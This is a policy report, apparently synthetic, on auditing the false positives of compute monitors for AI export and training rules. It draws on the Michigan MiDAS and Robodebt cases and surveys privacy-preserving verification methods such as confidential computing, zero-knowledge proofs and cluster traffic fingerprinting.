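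Better technology can reduce both false alarms and missed violations, but with any given technology, someone has to decide how to trade one against the other. The hypothetical monitor raises about 26 false alarms for every true one. If every flag leads to the same response, flagging is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a violation is more than 26 times the harm of a false alarm. A person who fears that one hidden training run could lead to a catastrophe will readily accept that ratio, but someone who thinks the rule does little good will not. Measurements of the monitor cannot settle this disagreement because it is about how much catching a violation matters.

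The harm from a false alarm depends on what the monitor does next. Explaining a job may take each of 26 lawful customers a few hours, whereas cutting them off could stop their businesses. A scheme can therefore set a low threshold of evidence for asking questions and a much higher one for suspending customers or reporting them to the government.

Estimates of the time needed for paperwork differ widely. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares a Bank Policy Institute survey, which found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each report, with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. If staff spent as long on each of the 499 false alarms in the compute example, they would spend about 10,700 hours in total by the survey's figure, or 1,000 by FinCEN's. Neither total includes the customers' time. Because lawful customers bear most of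 the burden of mistakes, a regulator that counts only its own burden will tend to set the threshold too low.

Setting a numerical reporting threshold also means choosing how many lawful people to involve. US banks must generally report cash deposits above $10,000 and suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. According to a FinCEN analysis that GAO cites, doubling both limits would have cut cash reports by 65 percent in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21 percent. This is probably because a cash report depends only on the amount, while a suspicious activity report also requires someone to find the transaction suspicious. A compute rule that covers everyone above a fixed number of chips or operations resembles the cash rule.

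The Treasury Department set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and that an adjusted limit would have eliminated at least 90 percent of cash reports in every year since 2014. From 2014 through 2023, law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4 percent of the cash reports that banks filed.

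## Independent audits of false positives and remedies for the wrongly flagged

An auditor who wants to know how often a monitor flags lawful customers must also examine customers it did not flag. When Michigan reviewed its automated unemployment-fraud findings in 2016 and 2017, officials reopened only cases that had ended in an accusation, so they learned how many accusations were wrong but not what share of innocent claimants the state had accused. No one appears to have published a procedure for auditing a compute monitor's false positives, though the statistics are old and simple.

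### Designing the audit

An audit could proceed in six steps:

1. Before looking at any case, the auditor writes down what counts as an error. Suppose the monitor flags undeclared training, and the customer was training a small, legal model that it forgot to declare. Someone has to decide in advance whether that flag is right.
2. The auditor draws cases at random from both the flagged and the unflagged workloads.
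3. Reviewers re-examine the cases without knowing which ones the monitor flagged. They need better evidence than the monitor had, such as the customer's own job records.
4. The auditor adds test workloads, some lawful and some in breach of the rule, without telling the monitor's staff which they are.
5. The auditor reports the results separately for each type of customer, such as universities, AI companies that only run finished models, and firms with complicated ownership.
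6. The auditor repeats the exercise after every change to the monitor's software, its thresholds or the chips it covers.

How an audit defines an error can completely change its result. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) explains that most people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. The reversed findings were therefore wrong about fraud but mostly right about overpayment. Michigan also often reversed a finding because an employer would not supply weekly wage records, which left it unclear whether the claimant was innocent. Auditors of compute monitoring will face similar uncertainty when customers have deleted their logs, and should report the error rate with and without such cases.

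The hypothetical monitor from the discussion of base rates was wrong about 499 of the 518 workloads it flagged. An auditor who reviewed only those 518 could calculate its precision but not its false-positive rate, which also depends on how many of the other 9,482 workloads were lawful. If nearly all of them were, the rate is 5 percent, but the auditor can't confirm this from the flagged cases because they contain no evidence about what the monitor missed.

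Random sampling is a poor way to find rare missed violations. If the auditor examined 1,500 of the 9,482 unflagged workloads and found no violation, the monitor could still have missed as many as 17, almost as many as the 19 it caught. Using test violations is much more efficient. A monitor that catches 59 out of 59 test violations very probably misses fewer than 5 percent of violations of that kind, although a real violator may use a disguise that the auditor didn't think of.

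Test cases are also the best way to study refusals that leave no record. An auditor could send a data center pairs of applications for the same computing power, identical except that one startup in each pair has a lawful Chinese minority investor. If the data center repeatedly rejects the startup with that investor and accepts the other, the auditor has evidence that the investor affects the decision, which a review of flagged accounts would not reveal. Housing agencies in the United States have long used paired applicants to detect discrimination.

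### How many cases the auditor needs

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a share p of lawful workloads. The chance that it flags none of n independent lawful workloads is:

(1 − p)^n

If a monitor's false-positive rate is 0.2 percent, the chance that it flags none of 1,500 lawful workloads is 0.998^1,500, or just under 5 percent. So if an auditor tests 1,500 lawful workloads and the monitor flags none, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.2 percent. For any other limit p, the auditor needs to test ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) lawful workloads without a flag, or roughly 3 ÷ p.

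| Limit on the false-positive rate | Lawful cases needed with no flags | With one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | About 2,370 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A limit of about 0.2 percent would suit the invented monitor, because false alarms would then be roughly as common as true ones.

A good monitor can easily fail this test. One that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of cases, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 1,500 cases without a flag. The auditor should therefore plan a larger sample that allows for a few flags, and fix its size beforehand. Otherwise the monitor's owner can keep testing until it passes. A monitor exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, and a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

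The cases also have to be independent, and 1,500 five-second recordings of one company's chatbot are not. Even 30 jobs from each of 50 customers would be much weaker evidence than 1,500 independent jobs, because one customer's jobs resemble each other. If the correlation between the monitor's errors on one customer's jobs is 0.3, the usual correction for clustered samples makes the 1,500 jobs equivalent to about 155 independent ones. The auditor could then rule out only false positive rates above roughly 1.9 percent.

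Small groups raise a similar difficulty. If universities ran 5 percent of the sampled jobs, the auditor would have 75 university cases, and finding no errors among them would rule out only an error rate above 3.9 percent. The auditor would need about 1,500 university cases to give universities the same assurance as everyone else.

Test workloads can fill some of these gaps cheaply. At the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues used in 2024, running 1,500 one-hour tests on eight-chip servers would cost about $67,000. The same tests on an 8,000-chip cluster would cost about $67 million. For the largest clusters, auditors would have to rely mainly on real customers' jobs, and there may not be 1,500 of those in a year. If there aren't, no sample could support a limit of 0.2 percent, so a person would have to investigate every flag.

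### A trial period without penalties

A regulator can collect this evidence before the monitor can harm anyone. During a trial period, the monitor runs normally and records whom it would have flagged, but nobody suspends or reports a customer as a result. The auditor still has to question some customers to learn what they were running. If the auditor chooses them at random from both the flagged and the unflagged, being questioned does not imply that a customer is under suspicion.

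The trial ends when the monitor meets an error limit that the regulator set at the start. With 10,000 large workloads a year, 1,500 would accumulate in about eight weeks. University workloads, at 5 percent of the total, would take three years to reach 1,500. In the meantime, the regulator could start using the monitor on other customers' workloads and treat flags on university workloads only as a reason to ask questions.

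The main drawback is that real violators escape punishment during the trial. If there was no monitor before, this makes nothing worse, but a trial that lasts for years becomes hard to defend. A regulator could reasonably allow action in a grave case if other evidence, such as forged company documents, independently supports the flag.

A new version of the software could run beside the old one, with no consequences for anyone it flags, until it passes the same test. Updates may be frequent. Kimpson's reference recordings of lawful work went out of date within days, so a yearly audit could certify a monitor that is already performing badly. Running a small batch of test workloads every week would catch this sooner.

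### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan met no such standard before putting the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, into service. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS identified suspected unemployment fraud and assessed penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 percent of the fraud findings examined in the state's first review were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) puts the number at 20,965 of 22,427. The completed official review covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

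| Who decided | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The state therefore withdrew about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent of the total, and began refunding more than $20.8 million. An audit of 20 randomly chosen findings would have exposed the problem in 2013. If 85 percent of all findings are wrong, the chance that at least half of such a sample is right is about 1 in 4,000.

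Findings that an investigator had handled were reversed less often, but the state may have sent investigators a different kind of case, so the difference doesn't measure how many errors they prevented. Their 44 percent reversal rate is still very bad. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals among these staff-handled cases. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person was working in weeks when they claimed benefits. An investigator who accepts that method will make the same mistake as the computer.

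The safeguard most clearly missing in Michigan was a real chance for claimants to answer before they were penalized. According to the Associated Press (2017), claimants alleged in a lawsuit that the state had sent its questions to online accounts, where they never saw them. In 15 percent of the reversals among staff-handled cases, the agency reversed its decision after reaching the claimant and getting new information. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's Auditor General also told the agency to better explain its fraud accusations.

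A right of appeal did not make up for this. People appealed only about 7 percent of the fraud findings from the period, so anyone judging the system by its appeals would have missed nearly all of its errors. Reform came from outside the appeals process. Michigan passed a law in 2016 requiring more notice and examination before a fraud finding (LegiScan, *MI HB4982*, 2016), and in January 2017 a federal judge halted collection until staff had reviewed each case and sent a new notice. A settlement the following month made the agency's later reforms binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

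### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar shortcut on a much larger scale. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income people had reported every two weeks while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and then correctly reported no income. Averaging would assign that person A$1,000 for every two weeks of the year, including the weeks after the job ended, and make it look as if they had been overpaid.

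The government issued debts to people who could not explain the discrepancy. Justice Beach records in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026) that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals do not give a false-positive rate because they leave out everyone the scheme examined but did not pursue.

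IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the official inquiry's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But people in the appeals system did find the error. The government kept the scheme going despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging and legal advice that the method was unlawful. Even when individual claimants won, the same calculation kept producing debts for others. Above all, Robodebt lacked someone with the power to stop the method once it had failed on review.

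The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such decisions. The government said it would consider a statutory agency for this, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. By April 2026, nothing had changed in the legal framework for automation, according to Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026). Chaney campaigns on the issue, so her assessment is not neutral.

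Compute monitors could repeat the averaging mistake. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that a cloud provider that cannot measure utilization could estimate a customer's total computing from billed chip-hours and a default utilization. If the default were too high, the estimate for the customer with 8,000 H100s described earlier would exceed the EU threshold even though the true total was well below it. Such an estimate is a fair reason to ask the customer for its records, but treating it as proof unless the customer can refute it would repeat Robodebt's method. Large AI developers could probably produce the records, but a small laboratory may have routinely deleted its logs, just as welfare claimants threw away old payslips.

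### Remedies for a flagged customer

The monitor should use more than one channel to notify a contact the customer has named. It should identify the job and dates, the rule it suspects the customer of breaking, and what evidence would settle the matter. It can do this without revealing the exact threshold that triggered the alarm. "Unusual activity on your account" would be too vague for an engineer to respond to.

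The reviewer and the customer should both have deadlines. If the customer has ten working days to reply, the reviewer could have another ten to decide, and the flag would lapse if no decision came. The reviewer needs authority to overrule the software and question its method. When several customers win appeals on the same ground, someone should have to suspend the test that flagged them, for everyone, until the auditor has checked it.

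The customer also needs service while the review continues. The Royal Commission wanted Australia's welfare agency to stop recovering a debt while the person disputed it, unless a law expressly allowed otherwise. A computing provider could similarly let an existing job run but refuse additional chips. Wrongly cutting off the customer with 8,000 chips would idle about $1.1 million worth of rented computing a day at 2024 prices. When a job looks dangerous enough to stop at once, the provider should first save the model's current state so training can resume. In such cases, the review should take hours or days instead of weeks.

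A wrong flag can also persist after a review has cleared it. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information, as banks do about fraud, to catch customers who spread work over several companies. This would close a gap, but one provider's mistake could then lead all of them to refuse the customer. The monitor would need to keep a list of everyone who received the flag, send them the correction, and get confirmation that they have changed their records.

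Compensation often comes late and misses people. Robodebt victims received about A$112 million in 2022, and the court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants registered, far fewer than the 433,000 people the government had pursued. The court also allowed up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme.

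Cloud customers could be easier to compensate because each lost chip-hour has a price. The provider could credit that amount automatically, and the customer could claim separately for larger losses, such as a delayed product. Making the monitor pay would shift some of the cost of false alarms away from lawful customers, but it would also give the monitor a reason to deny its errors. An outside reviewer should therefore decide disputed claims.

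None of this helps a company that a data center quietly turned away under the November 2026 export rule. Governments can hardly force a data center to accept every tenant, but they could require it to record any refusal made on export-control grounds and tell the applicant the reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then offer a quick ruling on whether the rule forbids the rental. If BIS found that it doesn't, the data center could still refuse the applicant, but it could no longer give the rule as its reason.

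### When notice would warn a real violator

The drawback of notifying flagged customers is that one running a forbidden job may delete the evidence or move the model to another country. For much the same reason, US law bars a bank from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them.

The objection justifies some secrecy but not permanent secrecy for every flag. To avoid warning 19 violators, the hypothetical monitor would leave 499 lawful customers unaware that they had been flagged. Secrecy is only possible while the monitor is gathering evidence, since a customer will notice when the provider cuts off its service. A rule that forbids penalties without notice would therefore hinder investigators little.

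The law could delay notice to a compute customer for a fixed period during an investigation, with a judge's approval for any extension. US wiretap law similarly requires that the target normally receive notice within 90 days after the tap ends, although a judge can postpone it for good cause. A compute customer should get the same delayed notice if the investigation ends without a charge, because an unexplained flag might otherwise affect its next license or contract.

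Some evidence may stay secret for longer, such as an intelligence report on a customer's owners. A lawyer with a security clearance could then examine it and argue for the customer. Britain and Canada use such advocates in some national security cases. Their great weakness is that they generally can't discuss the secret material with the person they represent without permission. They would therefore be more useful in disputes about ownership than in disputes about workloads, where a strange power trace may have an innocent explanation that only the customer's engineer knows.

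### Who audits, who pays and who grants access

Auditors tend to report more favorably on whoever chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Still, a similar arrangement would suit compute monitoring. Providers and chip makers could pay into a fund, and a body that does not run the monitor could assign the auditor.

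Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, the most developed proposal for auditors in this field, would instead have the importer of AI chips hire a private auditor. BIS would accredit the auditor, approve its plan, and penalize it for not carrying the plan out. About 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005 percent of their purchase price. Grunewald calls this an upper bound, but it comes to about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit to a foreign data center.

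Grunewald sets a target for detecting diversion but no matching limit on false reports. An importer that pays the auditor will complain about a false report against itself, but a renter inside the importer's data center has no such influence over the auditor.

Avellar and Grunewald would add audits of exporters' customer checks, though no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. Auditors would confirm that the exporter had screened its customers, and BIS staff would then review the high-risk submissions. Applicants the exporter rejected would probably not appear in those files. The checks could also generate false alarms. One proposal is to ask a data center at random to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. If the registry were a year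 out of date, a similar share of requests would be for chips that no longer exist, more than twice the 0.2 percent limit. They call for an investigation before any enforcement action, which would catch many such mistakes.

State laws on AI auditors do not address the wrongful flagging of cloud customers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, applies to large developers of frontier AI models. From January 2028, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. The auditor examines whether the developer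 complies with the act.

California's AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors, became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under other state laws. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarizes a draft that also banned conflicts of interest and unauthorized disclosure. Such rules would help anyone auditing a workload classifier, but they do not require anyone to audit one. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have state-approved private bodies certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits, but it would not cover monitoring errors.

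The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. The six companies that signed it, including Nvidia, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nvidia could ask its auditor to test how often Fleet Intelligence misjudges a chip's location, but the reported terms don't require it to.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, an existing public auditor, could start with the government's side of the problem. In May 2026, its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) assessed how BIS detected violations of the export controls on Russia and Belarus, and gave the department 60 days to produce an action plan. The office could also examine how many lawful sales and rentals of AI chips the rules have stopped. BIS holds the license applications, but any records of refused tenants are in private data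 centers abroad. An auditor would need the data center companies' consent, perhaps as a condition of their chip licenses. Customers would also have to agree in their rental contracts that an auditor bound by confidentiality may occasionally examine lawful jobs that nobody suspects.

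## Technical limits on what a monitor can learn

An auditor can measure a monitor's errors only by examining some customers' work closely. Day-to-day monitoring rarely needs that much detail, and a monitor cannot leak or misuse data it never received. The simplest protections are therefore limits on what the monitor collects and how long it keeps it. Cryptography and special hardware can also let a monitor confirm a fact without seeing the evidence, but most of these methods are still prototypes or designs.

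### Collecting less

A rule that lists the required data fields is better than one that requires "relevant usage data", which lets the monitor ask for more every year. A rule for a compute threshold can require only the customer number, chip model, chip-hours, site and month. Power traces and network logs reveal much more, and can stay with the provider unless a particular customer's usage needs explaining.

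Providers can also do this calculation themselves. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when it reaches a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. Nobody needs to look at the customer's data or code. Reaching the EU threshold takes at least 1.4 million chip-hours on H100s, so a warning set at half that minimum would come at 700,000, and the monitor would receive no information about customers below that level.

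The smallest useful report is the single yes or no that Sastry and colleagues hoped for in 2024. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the monitor chooses the questions. If it can ask whether a customer used more than any amount it names, it can halve the possible range with each answer, and after ten questions it knows the total to within a thousandth of the original range. The rule should therefore set the threshold and allow only one answer per reporting period.

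Deciding when to delete records is hard because a flagged customer may need old ones to dispute the flag. The monitor should keep that customer's records until the dispute ends and delete everyone else's quickly once the auditor has drawn its random sample. US export rules, by contrast, require records to be kept for at least five years.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities regulators built a large monitoring database that included personal data, then spent six years removing that data. The Consolidated Audit Trail records orders to buy and sell shares and options so that regulators can follow an order across markets. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told the stock exchanges to create it, and in July 2024 the exchanges reported that it was complete. The original plan covered customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and Social Security numbers.

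The SEC cut this back in stages:

- In March 2020 it dropped Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. Names, addresses and birth years stayed.
- In February 2025 it dropped those too, but only for individuals with US tax numbers.
- In January 2026 it extended the change to foreigners and companies, and required the operator to delete the personal details already in the database.

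Regulators can connect one person's trades across several brokers without storing names centrally. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) describes how the broker converts the customer's tax number into another value and sends only that value. A separate part of the system converts it again into a permanent identifier, which the broker never sees. The second step protects the tax number, because a nine-digit number has at most a billion possible values and anyone who knew the whole conversion could try them all. A regulator who wants a name has to ask the broker, which the SEC concluded was quick enough. It also concluded that the benefit of keeping names in one place no longer justified the risk from increasingly sophisticated attackers.

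Shorter retention was mainly meant to save money. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the agency had expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The exchanges proposed keeping most data for three years instead of six, and some options quotes for only six months. The SEC approved their package with changes in a second *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), dated March 27. Markets Media, a trade publication, reported the result in *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026).

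In the same order, the SEC rejected the exchanges' proposal to let only senior officers in three SEC divisions request certain data early. It said the exchanges' plan should not dictate how their own regulator works, and promised to set suitable controls itself. A compute monitor would probably react the same way to access limits written by cloud providers, so such limits need to come from a legislature or a court.

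The database is still running at the end of 2026. On November 20 the SEC proposed to take it over from the exchanges, saying that earlier changes had "permanently eliminated" the reporting of personal information (SEC, 2026). The proposed rule would let only authorized regulatory staff use the data, and only for regulatory purposes, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, and existing reporting continues in the meantime. Comments are open for 60 days after official publication, so a final decision is unlikely before 2027.

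The SEC's audit trail shows that a regulator can follow customers' activity without holding their names. A compute provider could likewise keep the ownership documents that the November export rule calls for and give the monitor only a customer number. This would protect compute customers less than it protects investors, because there are so few compute customers. Anyone in the industry could probably guess which company was renting 8,000 H100s in Malaysia. Removing data from one system also does not put it out of the regulator's reach. SEC staff still request customer details through a system older than the audit trail.

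### The information barrier

Nuclear inspectors have a harder version of the same problem. To confirm that an object is a warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal how to build one. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, conceals it, and compares it with a template recorded earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as real. It then shows a green light for a match or a red one for a mismatch. Laboratories in the United States, Russia, Britain and Norway have built prototypes, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm a warhead.

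Both countries have to trust the box, but the host fears that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector fears that it always shows green. A partial remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid secret electronics altogether. The host preloads simple neutron detectors with the exact opposite of the expected image, so a genuine warhead fills them all to the same level and a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector decides at random which detectors go with the reference warhead, so the host can't prepare a special set for a fake.

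Monitoring software is like inspecting warheads in that a device can measure a lot and report only one bit, and people have to trust the device. The analogy fails for comparison with a template, because warheads of one design are nearly identical and seldom change, while no two customers run the same job and engineers revise their code every day. An exact match could confirm that a customer ran a particular approved program, but matching could not show that a new program was lawful.

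Compute limits are better suited to another kind of warhead test, which checks whether an object has a certain property, such as containing more than a given mass of plutonium. A limit of fewer than 10^25 operations could be checked the same way, without a template. But a plutonium test relies on a detector that both sides have calibrated, and AI chips do not yet have an equivalent meter.

### Attestation with confidential computing

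Confidential computing, which is already on sale, is the closest thing to a working information barrier for software. It keeps data encrypted until it is inside the protected part of a chip, and the chip's attestation lets outsiders check which program is running there before they send any data.

A monitor could use this to examine records without seeing them. The provider and the customer would send encrypted logs to the protected area, where a program that both sides had inspected would check them against the rule. Only a signed verdict would come out, with proof of which program produced it, so the customer could not substitute a more lenient program undetected.

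Everyone would have to trust the chip maker, which controls the keys behind the signatures. An American cloud customer may accept this, but a government that already suspects Nvidia of installing backdoors will not. Researchers with physical access to the machines have also broken the protections of several such chips, and a data center operator has physical access all the time. Finally, the program can check only the logs it receives, so if the provider falsified them beforehand, the verdict will be wrong even though its signature is valid.

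Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, wrote that processors, AI chips and network chips can each provide evidence about themselves, but no tool yet combines this evidence into a statement about a whole data center. He proposed combining it and adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. A company might then prove that it runs a model with certain safeguards without revealing the model. This needs further research and, in Aarne's view, precise standards, because governments cannot require or negotiate over something undefined.

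### Commitments to training records

A monitor can also leave the records with the customer and still detect any changes to them. The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. The customer gives the monitor the hash today. If the monitor asks for the file next year, it can recalculate the hash and check that the two match. When the contents are easy to guess, as with a round number, the customer must add a secret random value before calculating the hash. Otherwise, the monitor could hash likely contents until one matched.

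Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied this idea to large training runs. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about the run to show how those weights were produced. An inspector with doubts could repeat a short stretch of training from one snapshot and check whether it led to the next. Governments would also track the chip supply so that nobody could assemble a large cluster outside the system.

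Until an inspector asks to see a record, the monitor learns almost nothing except that the record exists. Once the developer opens it, the inspector may see training data, code and weights, so the check should take place on protected equipment that reports only the result. The scheme is still a proposal, and it also depends on the chip's software taking accurate snapshots. In Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, cryptographic proof of training is among the least mature, although treaty verification would need it most.

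### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The company making the proof first commits to the data, then translates the calculation into a large set of equations that hold only if it followed every step correctly. The checker tests the equations at a few random points, which is enough because a false calculation fails at nearly every point. Random masking hides the underlying numbers.

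Whoever checks the proof has to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not the company or its chips. Making the proof takes a great deal of extra computing, but checking it is quick.

The time a proof takes depends heavily on what the company wants to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished language model performs on a test. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it cannot tune the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking them took less than half a second. Those timings are for separate components on a fairly short text, and the leading models are much larger, but an auditor could still tolerate that delay.

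*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls a model's training orders of magnitude more complex to prove than its answers. A training run repeats its calculation many times, and each step depends on the one before. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. They consider proof of a full run "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. Their own method avoids the problem by ignoring the training process, so it cannot show how much compute the developer used.

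Limited retraining takes less work to prove than ordinary training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers the case where a developer adjusts only a small add-on to an existing language model. A step covering 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) took about 17 seconds to prove, or 31 with a larger add-on, and less than a hundredth of a second to check. Proving ten thousand such steps one after another would take about 47 hours. At the same speed, a single machine would need around 260 years to prove a run over a trillion tokens, and ordinary training takes roughly ten times as much work per step to prove. More machines could divide the work, at additional expense.

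### Fingerprints of a cluster's traffic

Two rival governments may be unable to agree on any chip that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor a data center without one. A gateway on every cable that connects the data center to the outside world would hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the monitor, while the operator stores the original data. Later, the monitor would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would repeat the work and report whether it was what the operator had declared, so the monitor would never read the traffic itself.

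Each side controls some parts of the gateway and watches the other's. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light between two fibers, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the monitor, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before revealing it, and they combine the two so that neither can control the result. The monitor can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, but they would probably miss a single false record among many millions.

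The operator could still try to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. The gateway removes the easiest hiding places by overwriting unused fields in the traffic and releasing data at fixed times. The model's answers are a larger gap, because they can vary slightly between repeated runs and an operator could hide information in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a fully busy cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives exactly repeatable answers would reduce the leak.

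Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months, but they say it needs practical testing and trial attacks by specialists. They leave other problems to future work, including forbidden jobs whose results never leave the building and radio links that bypass the gateway.

The design also reduces privacy for people outside the agreement. The operator must keep all the traffic for as long as the agreement requires, which for a chatbot company includes users' questions and the answers. The monitor would learn less than under most schemes only because the company would store far more data. A short checking period followed by compulsory deletion would limit the harm to privacy.

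### Guarantee processors

Other engineers propose FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a design in which a second processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and examines every instruction and all the data going in or out. The second processor could count operations and release only the total, or only confirmation that the total was below a limit.

This method gives the monitoring device more information than any other described here. A flaw in the guarantee processor could expose the customer's entire job. The processor can also block work, so whoever controls its rules could stop a lawful customer. Ansari reports that the designers recommend security components with published blueprints, which should help outsiders look for flaws, though outsiders would still have to trust the factory to follow the blueprints.

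An alternative design spreads the control across the chip. Each of 10,000 small blocks would hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the blocks together would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but none would have an enclosure around it. Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing research and development, which on his scale means it is plausible but has no working prototype. No one has published how much a guarantee processor would slow the AI chip down.

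### One compute limit, checked three ways

The customer from earlier sections ran 8,000 H100s for 1,000 hours at 34 percent of peak speed, performing about 9.8 × 10^24 operations. It wants to show a monitor that it stayed below the limit of 10^25.

| Evidence | What the monitor receives | What else it can work out | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | About 29 billion sets of readings, one per chip per second | When the run started, stalled and ended, and how well the engineers used the chips | The provider, not to have edited the logs |
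| Signed total | The number 9.8 × 10^24 | How close the customer came to the limit and, with the bill, its average utilization | Whoever signed the total |
| Cryptographic proof | Confirmation that the total is below 10^25 | The period and the number of registered chips | The makers of the chips' meters and signing keys |

The bill shows that these chips could have performed at most 2.9 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. The signed total is 34 percent of that maximum, and an expert can use this percentage to judge how efficient the company's training methods are. A provider can prevent this disclosure by signing only the word "below" instead of the total. The monitor would then learn as little as it does from the cryptographic proof, whose only advantage is that the monitor does not have to trust the provider to be honest.

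Each chip would sign its own count of operations. The provider would then prove, without showing the counts, that they came from 8,000 different registered chips and added up to less than the limit. This requires 8,000 signature checks and one sum, so it should take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to prove the training itself. The obstacle is getting a trustworthy count from each chip's meter, because the proof would show only that the signed counts total less than the limit, not that the counts are accurate.

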